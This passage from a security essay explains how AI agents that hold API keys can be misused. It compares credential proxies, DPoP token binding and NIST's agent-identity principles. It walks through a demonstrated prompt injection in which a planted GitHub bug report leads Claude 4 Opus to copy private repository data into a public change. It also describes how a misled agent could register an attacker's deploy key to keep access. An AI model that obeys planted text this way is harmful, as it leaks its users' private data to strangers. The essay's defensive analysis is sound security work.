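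An attacker could also bypass the proxy if the real key can create other keys. GitHub lets administrators add deploy keys, which each give access to one repository. The fnox rule described earlier allows `POST` requests to every address under `/repos/hotel-example/`, including the one for adding a deploy key. If the real key has administrator rights, a misled agent could register a deploy key that the attacker made. The attacker could then copy the code from any computer, even after the developer cuts off the agent's access to the proxy. Other services return a newly created key in their reply, and a proxy that removes only the keys it already stores would pass the new one to the agent.

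GitHub and many other services let customers limit an API key's permissions, so NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, is too sweeping when it describes API keys as giving "broad, unscoped access". Someone misusing a key that only permits filing bug reports in one repository could do little worse than file false reports.

Limits on an agent's credentials are hard to choose in advance. A booking server does only a few things with a card, and its developers know what they are. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so its scope is "determined at runtime", as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Until someone has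 a good answer, many developers will probably grant agents too many permissions.

The payment industry has broad keys too. The hotel's API key for its processor may be able to charge or refund every stored card.

### A private repository and a public bug report

In May 2025, two researchers at Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated that an agent could disclose private data without disclosing a key. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The researchers set up a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private ones. The attack had four steps:

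1. The attacker filed a bug report in the public repository, as any GitHub user can.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open bug reports.
3. The model read the planted text and followed it into the private repositories.
4. It copied what it found there into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The copied material included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of private projects. The planted text did not look like an attack. Its opening contained praise for the project, regret that its author wasn't better known and a suggestion to read the introductory files in the author's other repositories (Willison, 2025, *GitHub MCP Exploited*).

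GitHub's software worked as intended. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see private data because the connection used the user's own account. A credential proxy with the hotel's fnox rule would have let a similar attack through, because each request would have gone to a permitted address with the placeholder in the correct header. A rule that allowed access only to the public repository would have stopped the agent from reading the others.

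Invariant Labs suggests a more flexible rule that lets an agent use any repository, but only one per session. This would have blocked the attack, though it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between projects. The company sells software that enforces such rules.

Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Hiding the key removes none of these. Restricting the agent to GitHub doesn't help much either, since the private data was on GitHub and the attacker collected it there.

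### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. In Norm Hardy's classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrites the bills, even though no one has stolen a password.

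The agent in the GitHub demonstration was a deputy of this kind, because it had the right to read private repositories that the attacker did not. AWS lists confused deputies among the older security problems that carry over to agents.

An attacker can also misuse a payment system's access, for example when a hotel server opens a vault session without checking whose card it is. The developer can fix this by adding that check. An agent is harder to fix because the attacker never makes a separate request that the software could check. Instead, the attacker plants text that reaches the model along with the user's instructions, and every request that follows carries the user's authority.

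Some newer models are better at resisting planted text. In the 2026 shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, the false product claim misled Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of trials. Those tests measured product recommendations, so the rate for leaking a repository may be quite different. Even 1.2% is high when attempts are free, because an attacker who planted 100 such texts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

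A booking system can also have exploitable bugs, as Heartland's web form did, but fixing a bug stops the attack that relied on it. No fix can ensure that a model never again acts on a false statement.

### Who can decline or refund a request

A card issuer can compare a payment with the customer's usual spending before approving it, and the customer can dispute the charge later. When GitHub receives a request to delete a repository, it checks that the key is valid and has permission. Some services also limit or flag unusual activity, but most have no equivalent of the issuer, which knows the customer and has its own money at risk.

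The law is also more developed for cards. At the Authenticate 2026 conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An agent that pays by card is therefore covered by rules written for human shoppers. Those rules don't cover an agent that deletes a customer database, so the hotel would have to rely on its contracts, its insurance or a lawsuit. There is law on acting for someone else, but it was written with estate agents and other human representatives in mind.

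A refund can restore stolen money, but nothing similar exists for disclosed information. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare could replace its exposed API tokens, but it had no way to make the stolen support cases private again.

The issuer's check can fail. In the wallet experiments by Anwar and colleagues, several banks approved purchases on cards that the customer had locked.

A credential proxy could do part of the issuer's job by holding risky requests until a person approves them. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval prompts start to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

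Issuers largely avoid this problem because they approve most payments automatically. A proxy could do the same if it had a profile of each agent's normal behaviour, but that behaviour changes with every new task. Human approval is therefore best saved for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a repository or adding a key.

### Binding a credential to its user

The cryptogram in a phone payment shows that the request came from the device that holds the secret key. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, which means that a service accepts it from whoever presents it. The nearest counterpart to a cryptogram is a method for OAuth tokens that Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard also known as RFC 9449. It works like this:

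1. The client, here the hotel's software, creates a private key and a matching public key. It signs its request for an access token with the private key and includes the public key.
2. The authorization server issues an access token that is bound to the public key.
3. The client signs a new proof for every request and sends it with the token.
4. The service checks that the proof is recent, fits the request and matches the key bound to the token.

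For a request to a service called `api.example`, the main part of the proof might be:

```json
{
  "jti": "q7Zt2LmXw9KdR4vB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example/issues",
  "iat": 1791547200,
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

`htm` and `htu` give the request's method and address, and `iat` gives the time. `jti` is a unique value that lets the service reject a second copy, much as the counter in a cryptogram does. A thief who finds the access token in a log can't use it without the private key.

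The proof covers less than a cryptogram does. It includes the request's method and address but not the message, which is like signing a payment without the amount. Fett and colleagues left the message out to keep the design simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to prevent changes in transit. Some signed requests cover more, such as Amazon's, whose signatures normally include a hash of the message.

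DPoP also complicates credential proxies. If the agent signed the proof, the `ath` claim would contain the placeholder's hash, and the service would reject the request after the proxy inserted the real token. The proxy would therefore have to keep the private key and sign the proof itself. This would also be safer because, without the key, nobody could use an access token leaked from the proxy's logs.

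DPoP does not stop an attacker who controls the client. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can get new proofs signed while the client is online, even if the private key is locked in hardware. Planted text that misleads an agent has the same effect when the proxy signs whatever the agent sends, so DPoP would have made no difference in the GitHub demonstration.

Proof of possession could have helped Drift's customers. If Salesforce had required each request to prove that the sender held a private key, and Drift had kept its private keys in hardware, the attacker could not have used copied tokens alone. The attacker might still have sent requests from inside Drift's systems, but only while that access lasted.

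It is hard to tell how many companies use DPoP. Semicolony's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, an undated reference page, lists FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for financial APIs, and the identity companies Auth0 and Okta. But FAPI 2.0 also permits another way of binding tokens, and Auth0 and Okta also offer ordinary bearer tokens, so the list does not show how often DPoP is used. DPoP cannot work with a plain API key, because the service never binds the API key to a public key.

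NIST recommends DPoP and short-lived tokens that work at only one service to protect against token theft. In September 2026, it also published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

### What substitution still prevents

Credential proxies are useful even if they do not stop every misuse. If the agent in the GitHub demonstration had held the real key in its context window, the attacker could have used the planted text to obtain the key as well as the private files, then used the key from another computer until someone revoked it. With a placeholder, the attacker gets only what they can persuade the agent to send.

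Revocation is easier too, because a developer who suspects an agent can remove its access at the proxy without searching for copies of the key or interrupting other programs that use it. But cutting off the agent does not cancel a deploy key it has already added, so the developer also has to check what the agent created.

If five agents use the same GitHub key, GitHub attributes all their requests to one account. A proxy that gives each agent its own placeholder can also log which agent made each request. NIST criticises shared credentials because they make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The proxy's log would show an agent reading a private repository and then writing to a public one, but not that a stranger's bug report had prompted the agent to do so.

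These are good reasons to use a proxy. Attackers stole stored credentials from CircleCI and Drift, while the GitHub case of a misled agent was a demonstration, so the newer problem should not distract from protecting stored keys.

### NIST and the missing rule-maker

No organisation yet does for agent credentials what the PCI Council does for card data. The closest candidate is NIST, whose National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products. In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project on identity for agents in businesses and asked how to identify agents, limit and delegate their access, record their actions and contain a successful prompt injection.

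The center received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this kind of project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start afresh. The project has since widened to include agents that act for consumers.

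On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should get involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

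The principles address confused deputies directly by calling for a combination of delegation, minimal permissions, separate policies and access decisions made predictably by ordinary rules. This is a sensible answer to the GitHub demonstration, where the model effectively determined whether reading the private files was part of the task. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

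Other groups are working on parts of the problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents depend on are "still maturing". It is also developing a way to exchange tokens that shows whom an agent is acting for. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which develops passwordless login standards, is doing early work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries named excessive privileges as a main concern in joint guidance on agents in May 2026.

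Much of this advice resembles the PCI Council's AI principles from 2025, but it lacks enforcement. Card networks can make merchants follow PCI DSS because merchants need the networks to get paid. GitHub, Google and Stripe each issue their own keys and set their own terms, so no single company or group has that power over agents.

NIST's project is due to produce a practice guide with example designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory. A hotel could copy one of those designs, but the guide would not require it to, and would not give an assessor a test for whether the sandbox of the hotel's agent is in scope.
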